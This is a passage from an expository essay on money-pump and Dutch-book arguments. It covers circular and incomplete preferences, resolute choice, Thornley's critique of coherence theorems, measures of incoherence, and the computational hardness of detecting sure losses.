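These schemes assume that the person's preferences are strong enough that a small payment doesn't reverse them, and that she reasons by backward induction. The coin scheme also assumes that she prefers one gamble to another if both offer the same chances of the same prizes but the first takes less money from her. Most importantly, the schemes assume that what it is rational for her to choose at any point depends only on what can still happen from there, which Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability. The resolute person violates this assumption, since her only reason for refusing to switch back is a plan she made earlier.

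### Money pumps against a foresighted traveller

Foresight protected the traveller because each driver made his offer only once. In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Rabinowicz removed this protection by having the exploiter keep making offers after a refusal.

Suppose there will be three offers, and a driver whose offer she refuses will repeat it at the next stage. Each ride still costs $50 and takes her to the next city in her circle. She will accept the last offer wherever she is, since it takes her somewhere she prefers and nothing comes after it. At the second offer, accepting leads to two more rides instead of one, and she prefers the city where two would leave her, so she accepts. At the first offer, accepting leads to three rides, ending in Berkeley, instead of two, ending in San Jose. She prefers Berkeley to San Jose by more than the extra fare, so she accepts that offer too. She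 pays $150 for the three rides and ends up where she started.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that she would still trust her own rationality after acting irrationally. The argument implies that she would never refuse the first ride. If she did refuse it, she might well doubt her prediction that she would accept the next two, and the argument fails without that prediction.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this problem by asking for the money first. Adapted to the traveller, who is in Berkeley, their scheme consists of up to three offers:

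1. She can pay $50 to stay in Berkeley and hear no more offers.
2. If she refuses, she can have a free ride to San Jose.
3. If she refuses that as well, she can have a free ride to San Francisco.

Accepting any offer ends the sequence, and refusing all three leaves her in Berkeley at no charge. At the third offer, she would choose San Francisco because she prefers it to Berkeley. At the second, she would therefore be choosing between San Jose now and San Francisco later, and she would choose San Jose. So refusing the first offer would take her to San Jose. She prefers Berkeley to San Jose even at a cost of $50, so she pays.

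This version needs only the weaker assumption that she stays rational, and trusts herself to stay rational, at points she can reach without a mistake. Suppose it were rational to refuse both of the first two offers. She would then choose rationally at the third and go to San Francisco, so she would have been wrong to pass up San Jose. So if refusing the first offer were rational, she would accept the second. But that would take her to San Jose, so she would have been wrong to pass up Berkeley at $50. Refusing the first offer therefore can't be rational.

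The exploiter can extract any sum, provided the agent's preferences always outweigh a difference of one cent. The exploiter lengthens the sequence and prices each offer one cent higher than the next. At every point, the agent would rather accept the current offer than wait for the next one, so she pays more than $1 million at the start to keep what she already has.

An agent could try to protect itself with a rule against any choice that might lead to an outcome it would not have picked from the full list. The rule would stop the traveller from paying in the three-offer scheme, because she would never pick Berkeley minus $50 from a list that included Berkeley. Gustafsson answers with a longer scheme in which chance decides which city she gets. Both of her initial options lead to gambles that she would not have picked from the full list, so the rule can't help her choose between them, and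 she pays.

Rabinowicz accepts that circular preferences leave even a foresighted agent open to exploitation, but he doubts that this makes the preferences irrational. He compares them with a reasonable distrust of one's own future judgement. Suppose a person holds a ticket worth $1 if some claim is true, and has good evidence for a credence of 0.6. She knows that someone will brainwash her tonight and reduce her credence to 0.2, and that tomorrow a bookie will offer her 25 cents for the ticket. She would then sell, so she is willing to pay 30 cents today to have the ticket locked away. She now values the ticket at 60 cents, so paying leaves her with 30 cents of value instead of the 25 cents from selling. But she would have been 30 cents better off, whether or not the claim is true, if she had kept the ticket and refused the bookie.

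Her beliefs about the claim and about herself are both well founded, but knowing about the brainwashing leads her to a dominated strategy. If she had not known about it, she would have paid nothing today and sold the ticket for 25 cents tomorrow, and no other strategy dominates that one.

### Whether keeping to a plan is a way out

A resolute agent can escape all of these schemes by planning to refuse every offer and then doing so, but it must first be able to choose a plan. Rabinowicz calls a circle of preferences benign if the agent could pick something acceptable when offered all the options at once, and vicious if it could not. A resolute traveller with a benign circle can settle on Berkeley and stay there, but one with a vicious circle has no acceptable plan to follow.

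Gustafsson considers several accounts of resoluteness and rejects all of them as replies to money-pump arguments. If the agent keeps to its plan while preferring to abandon it, it acts against a preference that already reflects everything it cares about. If it changes its preferences to fit the plan, it escapes the money pump by giving up the preferences under attack. If adopting a plan makes it unable to do anything else, it has an option that the original schemes did not include, and an exploiter can make that option expensive. And if it cares about keeping to plans for their own sake, it gives weight to a past decision after the reasons for it have gone, like someone who sits through a bad film because she has paid for the ticket.

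Edward McClennen, who introduced resolute choice, thought it a better policy than sophistication. Rabinowicz agrees that nobody can exploit a resolute agent, but he thinks rationality applies to one action at a time and so doesn't require resoluteness. His earlier paper, *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* (1995), proposes a compromise called wise choice. A wise agent predicts its later choices, as a sophisticated one does, but allows that adopting a plan may change its later preferences. Like resolute choice, wise choice requires giving up separability.

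Most of this dispute is about whether a resolute agent is rational. An agent disposed to keep to its plans is less exposed to dominated strategies even if philosophers consider it irrational. A designer or a training process that penalises losses could produce such an agent as easily as one with coherent preferences. But to avoid those losses, the agent must sometimes refuse what it would prefer at the moment of choice.

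### No theorem connects expected utility with avoiding dominated strategies

For more than a decade, writers on AI safety claimed that, according to certain theorems, an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless it maximises expected utility. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the theorems they cited and found none with that conclusion.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that an agent maximises expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy the four axioms. It has nothing to do with losses, and neither does a similar theorem by Leonard Savage, which derives the agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences. The Dutch Book theorem does concern sure losses, but it constrains only credences. The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that expected utility is required, because it proves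 that a policy for acting on observations escapes domination if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, which are two of the axioms that need defending. According to Thornley, Omohundro's argument has a similar gap, because it assumes that non-circular preferences must rank every pair of options.

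Money-pump arguments connect the axioms with losses, but their conclusions are not theorems, because they depend on assumptions, such as separability, that an agent might not satisfy.

*Let's look for coherence theorems*, a reply to Thornley, tries to state the missing theorem precisely and finds a counterexample. A player can refuse to play and get a middling outcome, or can name a whole number. The outcome is bad if the number matches a hidden one and good otherwise. Refusing is not a dominated strategy, because any number the player might name does worse than refusing if it is the hidden one.

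But refusing never maximises expected utility. Let l, r and w be the utilities of losing, refusing and winning, with l < r < w. If a number has probability p of being the hidden one, naming it has expected utility (1 − p)w + pl, which is greater than r whenever p is less than (w − r)/(w − l). There are infinitely many whole numbers and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so some of those probabilities are below this threshold, however bad losing is. A player who refuses therefore avoids dominated strategies but doesn't maximise expected utility for any probabilities or utilities.

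The same article derives the theorem for single-turn games from the complete class theorem, and leaves open whether it holds for games with a fixed maximum length. The single-turn result presumably requires a finite number of options, since a single turn could consist of naming any whole number. A commenter objected that a player who refuses every bet that could lose is passing up money it could have made. The objection is fair, but it also shows that avoiding dominated strategies demands little, since an agent can do it by being extremely timid.

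### Incomplete preferences

In Thornley's main counterexample, someone has to choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still has no preference after the dollar is added, she has what Thornley and Gustafsson call a preferential gap. Her preferences then violate completeness, and no utility function can represent them, because it would have to assign each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is greater.

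Gaps are common, at least in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* notes that valuing two very different things on a common scale may be too taxing even when it is possible. Gustafsson doesn't count an unfinished comparison as a gap, because he takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two things if one were to compare them. A person's preferences can therefore be complete even if she hasn't compared everything, just as a calculator can add without storing every sum. She has a gap only if she would still find no ranking after making the comparison.

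The person prefers the egg (A) to the egg minus a dollar (A-minus) and has a gap between the album (B) and each of them. She starts with A and knows she can exchange it for B, and then B for A-minus. She may accept each exchange because she doesn't prefer what she gives up to what she gets. If she accepts both, she has paid a dollar for an egg she could have kept for nothing.

Her preferences don't require her to make both exchanges, since they also allow her to refuse either one. Thornley proposes a rule that would prevent her from making both, by forbidding her to choose anything she prefers less than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up A, she won't take A-minus, so she keeps the album.

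The rule never requires her to act against a preference if her strict preferences are transitive and she foresees her later choices. Suppose she has turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. If she prefers X to Y, the rule requires her to take Z. This could go against her preferences only if she preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, she would also prefer X to Z, so both remaining options would be worse than X. She would have foreseen this and would not have turned X down.

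Gustafsson has a stronger money pump for incomplete preferences, in which the exploiter makes up to four offers. As in the traveller's case, accepting any of them ends the sequence:

1. She can keep the egg and pay $1.
2. She can keep the egg and pay $2.
3. She can exchange the egg for the album.
4. She can exchange the egg for the album and pay $1.

At the fourth offer, she might do either, because of the gap. If she is cautious, she will therefore accept the third, since refusing it could leave her with the album minus $1 and could not get her anything she prefers to the album. The second offer is then a choice between the egg minus $2 and the album, and again she might do either. So she will accept the first offer, because refusing it could cost her $2 and could not get her anything she prefers to the egg minus $1. She therefore pays $1, although refusing all four offers would have cost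 nothing.

Thornley's rule defeats this scheme. Once she has refused the album, she won't accept the album minus a dollar, and once she has refused to pay $1, she won't pay $2. If she refuses the first offer, she can therefore end up only with the egg or the album at no cost, so she has no reason to pay.

Gustafsson considers a similar policy, on which an agent keeps to a plan unless it prefers to abandon it. He concedes that this policy would block his argument if rationality required it, but he denies that it is required. By the fourth offer, the agent can no longer get the album without paying, so Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in accepting the album and paying a dollar. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects, by contrast, that such arguments work only if agents ignore their own past choices.

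To answer the question of exposure, we need only show that an agent could follow the rule and would have a reason to. An agent that follows it gives up nothing by its own standards and avoids losses it cares about. The rule would be much less attractive to the traveller. If she had refused to pay $50 and then refused San Jose, the rule would forbid San Francisco, which she likes less than San Jose. She would have to stay in Berkeley although she would rather be in San Francisco, so with circular preferences the rule becomes a form of resoluteness.

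An agent with incomplete preferences is also still exposed if it has circular preferences like the traveller's or the preferences in Arbital's Allais example. Thornley points out that Gustafsson's arguments for the remaining axioms assume completeness. But Gustafsson also argues for weaker conditions without assuming completeness. One of these conditions rules out circular preferences, and another rules out the Allais preferences.

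### Whether the rule fills in the gaps

Critics object that Thornley's rule gradually makes the agent's preferences complete, which they call "trammelling". After exchanging the egg for the album, the person always refuses the egg minus a dollar, just as she would if she preferred the album. If enough choices restrict later ones in this way, she might eventually behave like someone with complete preferences. Thornley needs the preferences to stay incomplete because he wants to use them to design AI systems that don't resist being shut down.

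Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) defends the proposal with formal results. Petersen's version of the rule tells the agent to consider the plans that are acceptable to it now and choose any of them that no other such plan strictly dominated at an earlier point. The results require that the agent's preferences contain no circle with a strict preference in it, and they cover each way of choosing over time:

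- A naive agent that follows the rule never ends up with a dominated plan, either when it knows what will happen or when the probabilities of events don't depend on what it plans to do after them.
- A sophisticated agent that follows the rule is also safe, even when those probabilities do depend on its plans. Without the restriction on earlier domination, backward induction is not enough to protect it.
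- A resolute agent is safe by construction, because it never carries out a plan that looked worse than another when it chose.

Petersen replies to the objection about trammelling by distinguishing what an agent may choose, must choose and does choose. A hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare hay with water may set off arbitrarily towards the hay. An observer can then predict where it will stop, but this doesn't show that the mule preferred hay, since it could equally have set off towards the water. Similarly, the person refuses the egg minus a dollar as part of a plan she was free not to adopt.

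This reply assumes that the agent can consider all of its plans at the start. Petersen proves that, in some cases where the agent faces unexpected choices, no gaps close if those choices involve only familiar options. If new options appear, some gaps may close, but only up to a permanent limit that depends on how many options the agent cannot compare with one another.

A critic in the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replied that the proposal "just frontloads all the trammelling", because the agent settles everything when it chooses its first plan. The objection seems partly right, since anyone who watches the agent only once will see behaviour that fits some utility function, as the argument from capability predicts. An observer could see the difference only by putting the same agent in the same situation many times and watching it adopt different plans. But trammelling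 would not increase exposure, because if the gaps did close, the agent would have moved towards full coherence without following a dominated strategy on the way.

Another objection is that complete preferences are simpler. If an agent's preferences meet Petersen's condition, the gaps in them can all be filled to give a complete and transitive ranking. An agent that uses this ranking doesn't need to remember what it has turned down. If design or training favours simple agents, it may produce complete preferences even though incomplete ones would have been just as safe from dominated strategies. This is a reason to expect completeness, but it doesn't depend on avoiding dominated strategies.

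Gaps also make it less clear which strategies count as dominated when chance is involved. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide which of two boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, then adds a dollar to the right-hand box.

| Choice | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left box | Egg | Album |
| Right box | Album + $1 | Egg + $1 |

If a dollar isn't enough to settle the choice between egg and album, the person prefers neither box in either column, so taking the left box is not a dominated strategy. But each box gives her an even chance of the egg or the album, and the right one adds a dollar either way. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that she is rationally required to prefer the right box. Petersen's agents would also take it, because Petersen represents incomplete preferences with a set of utility functions, and every function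 that values an extra dollar ranks the right box higher. An agent that compared the boxes only column by column could take the left one without being exposed to a dominated strategy, but it would still seem to be making a mistake.

Exposure can therefore reach zero before coherence is complete. An agent whose only incoherence is gaps in its preferences can avoid all exposure by remembering what it has turned down, without ever acting against a preference. An agent that violates only continuity also has no exposure, since no money pump works against it. For an agent with circular or Allais preferences, foresight is not enough. It must also be willing to refuse what it prefers at the moment of choice. Otherwise, an exploiter who knows its preferences can charge it for protection from its own later decisions, however well it reasons.

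## Whether smaller incoherence means smaller sure losses

A bounded agent can never be perfectly coherent, but correcting some of its mistakes often still helps protect it from sure losses. Whether it helps depends on which credences the agent corrects and how we measure the result.

### Turning a Dutch book into a number

An exploiter can double an incoherent agent's sure loss by doubling every bet, so the size of the loss alone doesn't measure how incoherent the agent is. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, therefore divide the sure loss by the size of the bets. An agent's rate of incoherence is the largest such ratio that any set of bets can achieve against its credences.

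In one of their examples, an agent will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if some event happens, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. An exploiter who sells one of each takes $1.20 and pays out $1, so the agent loses 20 cents. The exploiter does best with equal stakes. If one ticket pays $1 and the other $1.40, at the same price per dollar of payout, the sure loss falls to 4 cents, and it disappears once the larger ticket pays 1.5 times as much as the smaller. With equal stakes, the rate of incoherence is 0.2 if we divide the sure loss by the largest stake, or 0.1 if we divide it by the sum of the stakes.

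The earlier *Two Measures of Incoherence* (1998) instead measures a bet by the money one side must set aside to cover it. This gives odd results for certainties. If we divide by the most the agent could lose, someone who pays $1.01 for a guaranteed dollar has the same rate, 1, as someone who pays $5 for it. Dividing by the stakes avoids this problem.

Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* applies the measure to credences that are too low. Joshua has a credence of 0.2 that a coin will land heads and 0.2 that it will land tails. An exploiter buys a $1 ticket on each outcome from him for a total of 40 cents and collects a dollar, so Joshua loses 60 cents on stakes of $2, a normalised loss of 0.3. If he raises both credences to x, where x is at most 0.5, the normalised loss is (1 − 2x)/2. It falls to 0.15 when x is 0.35 and to zero when x is 0.5.

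De Bona and Staffel (2021) explain in *Updating Incoherent Credences* that if no single stake can exceed $1, the largest sure loss in dollars equals the total amount by which the agent would have to change its credences to make them coherent. This total is called the Manhattan distance. Joshua would have to raise his two credences by 0.6 altogether, which matches the 60 cents he can lose. With many credences, this distance can be very hard to compute.

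### A path that reduces exposure and improves accuracy

In 2018, De Bona and Staffel proved that any incoherent agent can move towards coherence in a way that both reduces its largest normalised sure loss and makes its credences more accurate, whatever the world is like. The agent does this by moving its credences part of the way in a straight line towards a suitable coherent set.

The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, adds up the squared differences between the agent's credences and the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better. Joshua's credences of 0.2 and 0.2 score 0.68 however the coin lands, because one is wrong by 0.8 and the other by 0.2. Credences of 0.35 and 0.35 score 0.545, and credences of 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.5.

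The result holds for accuracy measures that, like the Brier score, meet four conditions. They must add up separate penalties for each credence, change continuously, and be strictly proper, meaning that anyone with coherent credences expects those credences to score better than any others. They must also be convex, so that the penalty halfway between two sets of credences is never more than the average of the two penalties. For any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set scores better in every state, and convexity ensures that every point on the straight line towards it does too.

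Exposure falls for a similar reason. Suppose an agent moves its credences halfway towards any coherent set of credences. The midpoint between that set and the coherent set nearest to the agent's original credences is also coherent, since a mixture of coherent credences is coherent. The agent's new credences are half as far from this midpoint as its original credences were from the nearest coherent set, so its largest sure loss has fallen by at least half. This holds whether we divide the loss by the largest stake or by the sum of the stakes.

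The result doesn't apply to every reduction in exposure. If Joshua raises only his credence in tails, from 0.2 to 0.5, he halves his normalised loss to 0.15. But if the coin lands heads, his Brier score rises from 0.68 to 0.89, so he is less accurate than before.

Agents whose credences are not on the same path may also rank differently on different measures. Suppose P and Q each have credences about three independent coins. P has credence 0.7 in heads and 0.7 in tails for the first coin, and 0.5 in each for the other two. Q has credence 0.6 in each for all three.

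| Measure | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sure loss if no stake exceeds $1 | $0.40 | $0.60 |
| Largest sure loss if the stakes add up to $1 | $0.20 | $0.10 |
| Squared distance to the nearest coherent credences | 0.08 | 0.06 |

By the measure in the bottom row, Q is less incoherent than P. But an exploiter who can bet a dollar on every ticket can take more from Q than from P, because Q's mistakes are smaller but affect more coins. An exploiter with only a dollar to stake in total would do better against P. So smaller incoherence means smaller sure losses only if the measure of incoherence reflects the bets an exploiter could make.

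The squared distance is the largest improvement in Brier score that the agent could have guaranteed by holding other credences. Other credences could have improved P's score by at least 0.08 in every state, and Q's by at least 0.06. To conclude that Q is epistemically better, we also need the principle that missing a smaller guaranteed improvement is better than missing a larger one. That principle is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the theorem, and P may still turn out to be more accurate than Q.

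### Corrections that stop halfway

An agent can also become more exposed by responding correctly to evidence. Suppose exactly one of two candidates will win an election, and an agent gives each a credence of 0.5. A reliable poll then justifies a credence of 0.8 in the first candidate. The agent makes this change but fails to lower its credence in the second. It will now pay 80 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the first candidate wins, and 50 cents for the same kind of ticket on the second. If it buys both, it spends $1.30 and gets back $1 whoever wins, a sure loss of 30 cents.

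If the first candidate's probability of winning really is 0.8, we can compare the agent's exposure with its expected accuracy at each stage.

| Credences in the two candidates | Sure loss on two $1 tickets | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | $0 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 and 0.5 | $0.30 | 0.41 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | $0 | 0.32 |

Halfway through the correction, the agent has better credences than it started with, by the best available estimate, but is more exposed to sure losses. This is consistent with De Bona and Staffel's theorem, which is about agents that start out incoherent and move straight towards coherence. The agent could have avoided the exposure by changing both credences together, through 0.6 and 0.4, then 0.7 and 0.3. This is easy with two credences, but an agent with thousands of connected credences may take in evidence much faster than it can work out the consequences. Better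 information without more computation may therefore increase its exposure.

### Learning from incoherent credences

In *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, Babic examines what happens when incoherent agents learn something new. His two agents, A and B, have credences about a coin's chance θ of landing tails. Each spreads its credence over the values from 0 to 1 along a curve, and the area under the curve should be 1. The area is infinite for A's curve, 1/(1 − θ), and π for B's, 1/√(θ(1 − θ)). Statisticians often start from curves like these when they have little information.

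To apply Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies the height of its curve at each value of θ by the probability of the observed result, then rescales the curve so that its area is 1. Babic omits the rescaling because it would remove the incoherence he wants to study. A's original curve also has no finite area to divide by. He then considers a single toss.

| | Area under A's curve | Area under B's curve |
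|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | Infinite | 3.14 |
| After tails | Infinite | 1.57 |
| After heads | 1 | 1.57 |

B is less incoherent than A before the toss and after tails. After heads, A is perfectly coherent but B is still incoherent. Babic concludes that ranking agents by incoherence can be a matter of luck, since neither agent controls the coin. B's area falls by the same amount after heads or tails, so only A's incoherence depends on the result. Neither agent ends up more incoherent than it was before the toss.

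Babic criticizes the argument from accuracy, but he accepts that reducing incoherence makes an agent less vulnerable to Dutch books. His example also bears on exposure, though, if we read the areas as prices. Before the toss, A would pay any amount for a ticket that is certain to pay $1. After heads it would pay exactly $1, and after tails it would still pay any amount.

The example's weak point is that it omits rescaling, without which even a coherent agent can become incoherent. For instance, a flat curve of height 1 becomes 1 − θ after heads, and the area under it falls from 1 to one half. Babic replies that theorists who care only about full coherence have no reason to object to rescaling, but that it removes the incoherence that others want to compare by degree.

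An example from De Bona and Staffel's paper shows what omitting this step can cost. An agent has a credence of 0.4 that A and B are both true, 0.4 that only B is, and 0.2 that B is false. These are coherent. If the agent learns B, Bayesian updating, also called conditionalisation, would give it a credence in A of 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. But it plans to use the unscaled figure of 0.4. An exploiter who knows this plan can make three bets:

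1. Before the agent learns whether B is true, the exploiter sells it a ticket worth $1 if A and B are both true, for 40 cents.
2. The exploiter also sells it a ticket worth 40 cents if B is false, for 8 cents.
3. If the agent learns that B is true, the exploiter buys from it a ticket worth $1 if A is true, for 40 cents.

The agent pays 48 cents for the first two tickets. If B is false, it gets 40 cents back from the second. If B is true, it sells the third ticket for 40 cents, and the first ticket covers any payment it then owes on A. It loses 8 cents either way. Philosophers call this a Dutch strategy because the agent makes some of the bets after learning something.

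De Bona and Staffel respond to Babic by changing the updating rule while keeping the aim of approximating coherence. Their condition, tolerant conditionalization, requires that an agent's plans for learning not increase the largest sure loss its present credences allow. For a coherent agent, this is the same as ordinary conditionalization. An incoherent agent can satisfy it by finding a coherent set of credences as close as possible to its own and planning to adopt the credences that result from conditionalizing that set.

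In one example, Jane and Clara each have credences of 0.4 that A and B are both true, 0.4 that only B is true, 0.9 that B is true and 0.1 that B is false. The first two should add up to the third, but they don't, so both women are exposed to a sure loss of 10 cents when no stake exceeds $1. If Jane plans to have a credence of 0.5 in A after learning B, her largest sure loss stays at 10 cents. Clara plans to have a credence of 0.3, which raises hers to 23 cents. Any planned credence between 4/9 and 5/9 would have kept it at 10 cents.

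An agent with finitely many credences between 0 and 1 can always find such a plan, and its credences after learning will be coherent whatever the evidence is. This result doesn't cover Babic's agent A, because its curve is infinitely far from every coherent one. De Bona and Staffel don't offer tolerant conditionalization as a procedure people could follow or as a strict requirement. An agent that discovers which mistake caused its incoherence should correct it, even if that violates the condition.

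Obeying an additional rule can even increase exposure. Coherent agents obey the ratio formula, which says that the credence in A given B equals the credence in both divided by the credence in B. Suppose Jane's credence that B is false were 0.2 instead of 0.1. If she followed the formula, her conditional credence would be 0.4/0.9, or 4/9, and her largest sure loss would be about 14 cents. If she broke it with a conditional credence of 0.5, her largest sure loss would be only 10 cents, because the nearest coherent credences lower her credence in B to 0.8, and 0.4/0.8 is 0.5. An agent that can't correct all of its mistakes may therefore be safer breaking a rule that an ideal agent would follow.

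### When less exposure leads to worse decisions

Konek doesn't dispute that moving towards coherence can make an agent less exposed, but he denies that less exposed credences are always better for making decisions. Suppose Joshua, whose credences in heads and tails are both 0.2, knows that the coin's chance of heads is 0.2. He must choose between two options with these utilities:

| Option | Heads | Tails |
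|---|---|---|
| F | 3 | 4 |
| G | −1 | 6 |

Given the known chances, the expected utility of G is 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 6 = 4.6, and that of F is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.8. G is the better choice whenever the probability of heads is below 1/3. Joshua will therefore choose G if he starts from his credence in heads, but F if he starts from his credence in tails and gives heads the remaining 0.8. Konek evaluates the two credences separately, and the table shows which option Joshua would choose using each one as he changes them.

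| Credences in heads and tails | Normalised sure loss | Heads credence recommends | Tails credence recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.3 | G | F |
| 0.35 and 0.35 | 0.15 | F | F |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | F | F |
| 0.2 and 0.5 | 0.15 | G | F |
| 0.2 and 0.794 | 0.003 | G | G |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0 | G | G |

Moving both of Joshua's credences towards 0.5 removes his exposure, but it also removes the one good recommendation he had. Moving only his credence in tails towards the known chance of 0.8 reduces his exposure just as quickly, and eventually both credences recommend G.

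Konek also compares credences of 0.2 and 0.794 with credences of 0.5 and 0.5. The first pair is still slightly exposed to sure loss and the second is not, yet by the known chances the first pair does at least as well in every choice between two options that depends on this toss, and better in some. So the amount of exposure doesn't measure how well credences guide action. A defender of approximate coherence could reply that Joshua should never have moved towards 0.5, because he knew the chances, and Staffel recommends going straight to the nearest coherent credences only when the agent has no information that favours another route. But the comparison between the two pairs doesn't depend on how Joshua should have revised his credences.

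This objection leaves the link between incoherence and sure loss intact. F has lower expected utility than G, but it isn't dominated, because F does better if the coin lands heads. Someone with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 will choose poorly here without following a dominated strategy.

Konek proposes replacing the Dutch-book measure with what he calls guidance value. For each possible choice between two options, we take the option a credence recommends and measure how far its utility falls short of the better option's utility in the actual state. We then average these shortfalls over all such choices, giving more weight to those the agent is more likely to face. Levinstein uses the same theorem, due to Mark Schervish, to show that such averages yield the kinds of accuracy measure that theorists already accept. For any incoherent credences, some coherent set has a smaller average shortfall in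 every state.

With this measure, Konek can recover most of De Bona and Staffel's conclusion. Some small move towards coherence improves both accuracy and guidance value in every state, provided the accuracy and guidance value measures are similar enough. The move also reduces the largest normalised sure loss, because it goes straight towards a coherent set. The proof doesn't require convexity, so it covers some accuracy measures that the earlier result leaves out.

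The condition that the measures be similar excludes some combinations. Each measure in effect gives a weight to every threshold between 0 and 1 at which a decision could change, like the 1/3 in Joshua's case. The logarithmic score gives most weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, and the spherical score gives most to those near the middle. Suppose an agent has credences of x = 0.9 in a claim and y = 0.2 in its negation. A shared improvement exists only if xy/((1 − x)(1 − y)) exceeds a number that compares the weights the two scores give to thresholds of 0.9 and 0.2. Here the expression equals 2.25 and the number is about 2.35. So if one score measures accuracy and the other measures guidance value, no small move towards coherence is guaranteed to improve both.

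Konek admits that he has no general argument that an agent's two measures must be similar. Guidance value depends on which decisions the agent is likely to face, so a correction guaranteed to help in one setting may not be guaranteed to help in another. His proof also covers only agents with credences in a single claim and its negation.

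## How hard it is to detect one's own sure losses

An agent can't correct an incoherence that it hasn't found, and some are hard to find. Finger (2019), in *Quantitative Logic Reasoning*, describes a doctor who thinks that everyone with a certain disease has at least two of three genes. Studies show that each gene is present in 60 per cent of patients, so for each gene she has a credence of 0.6 that a randomly chosen patient has it. Her hypothesis implies that the patient lacks at most one gene, so she also has a credence of 1 that the patient has at least one of any two genes.

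An exploiter sells her $1 tickets on the three pairs for $1 each and buys $1 tickets from her on the three genes for 60 cents each. She pays $3 and receives $1.80, so she is down $1.20 before any ticket pays out.

| Genes the patient has | She collects on pairs | She pays on genes | Her total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | −$1.20 |
| One | $2 | $1 | −$0.20 |
| Two | $3 | $2 | −$0.20 |
| Three | $3 | $3 | −$1.20 |

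She loses money in every state, including those her hypothesis rules out. The mistake is easy to explain afterwards, because her hypothesis requires an average of at least two genes per patient but her credences imply 1.8. However, any five of the six credences are coherent together, so she could check them a few at a time and find nothing wrong.

### Checking coherence in general

Three yes-or-no claims allow eight states, and each further claim doubles the number. With 100 claims there are about 10³⁰ states, and a computer that examined a billion every second would need about 40 trillion years to examine them all. The doctor's table is therefore impractical for that many claims, and the agent needs a method that doesn't examine every state.

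Computer scientists judge such methods by how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, n. They generally consider polynomial growth, such as n², feasible and exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, infeasible. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, compares the gap to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. The class NP contains the problems for which a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time, even if finding one is hard, as with a large Sudoku. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and is at least as hard as every other problem in NP, so a fast method for one NP-complete problem would yield a fast method for all of them. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists, but nearly all experts assume none does.

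*Probabilistic Satisfiability* (Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou, 1988) studies a problem that the computer scientist Nils Nilsson had proposed. Given a list of "or" statements, such as "gene 1 or gene 2", and a probability for each, the problem is to decide whether any assignment of probabilities to the states gives every statement its listed probability. Such an assignment exists exactly when the listed probabilities are coherent, which, by the Dutch Book theorem and its converse, means that they do not allow a sure loss.

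Coherent credences have a short proof of their coherence. Finger describes three observers of an ant colony. One reports that at least 75 per cent of the ants have mandibles or can carry leaves, another that at most a third have mandibles or can't carry leaves, and another that at most 15 per cent have mandibles. Describing one possible colony is enough to show that the reports are compatible: 20 per cent of the ants have neither feature, 5 per cent have only mandibles, 70 per cent can only carry leaves and 5 per cent have both. With m credences, such a description needs at most m + 1 states, however many states there are. Deciding whether credences are coherent is therefore in NP.

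The problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP. If every listed probability is 1, the question is whether all the statements can be true together, which was the first problem proved NP-complete. Georgakopoulos and colleagues showed that checking whether the probabilities are consistent remains NP-complete even when no statement has more than two parts, although checking whether such statements can all be true is easy.

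Their proof uses a map-colouring puzzle. Suppose an agent hears that someone has coloured a map in red, green and blue so that neighbouring countries always differ. For each country, the agent has a credence of 1/3 in each colour. These credences are coherent exactly when such a colouring is possible. If one is, rotating its colours gives two more, and assigning each of the three colourings a probability of 1/3 produces the agent's credences.

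France, Germany, Belgium and Luxembourg all border one another, so three colours aren't enough to give neighbours different colours. An exploiter can sell the agent four tickets, one for each country, that pay $1 if that country is red, for $1.33 in total. The exploiter can also sell it six tickets, one for each pair of countries, that pay $1 if the two are not both red, for $6 in total. The ten tickets cost $7.33 and never pay more than $7 altogether, so the agent loses at least 33 cents. For a large map, though, nobody knows how to check quickly in every case whether three colours are enough.

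### A set of bets that contains a logic puzzle

An even simpler construction turns a logical problem into a question about sure losses. Suppose an agent sells tickets on n conjunctions, or "and" statements. Each ticket costs $1 and pays $(n + 1) if its conjunction is true. If the exploiter buys one of each, the agent takes in $n. The agent keeps all of this if every conjunction is false, but if at least one is true, it pays out at least $(n + 1) and loses at least $1. The agent therefore faces a sure loss exactly when at least one of the conjunctions is true in every possible case.

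Each ticket in a set of three pays $4. The first set below has tickets on "rain and wind", "rain and no wind", and "no rain". The second replaces "no rain" with "no rain and wind".

| Weather | Agent's total, first set | Agent's total, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, wind | −$1 | −$1 |
| Rain, no wind | −$1 | −$1 |
| No rain, wind | −$1 | −$1 |
| No rain, no wind | −$1 | +$3 |

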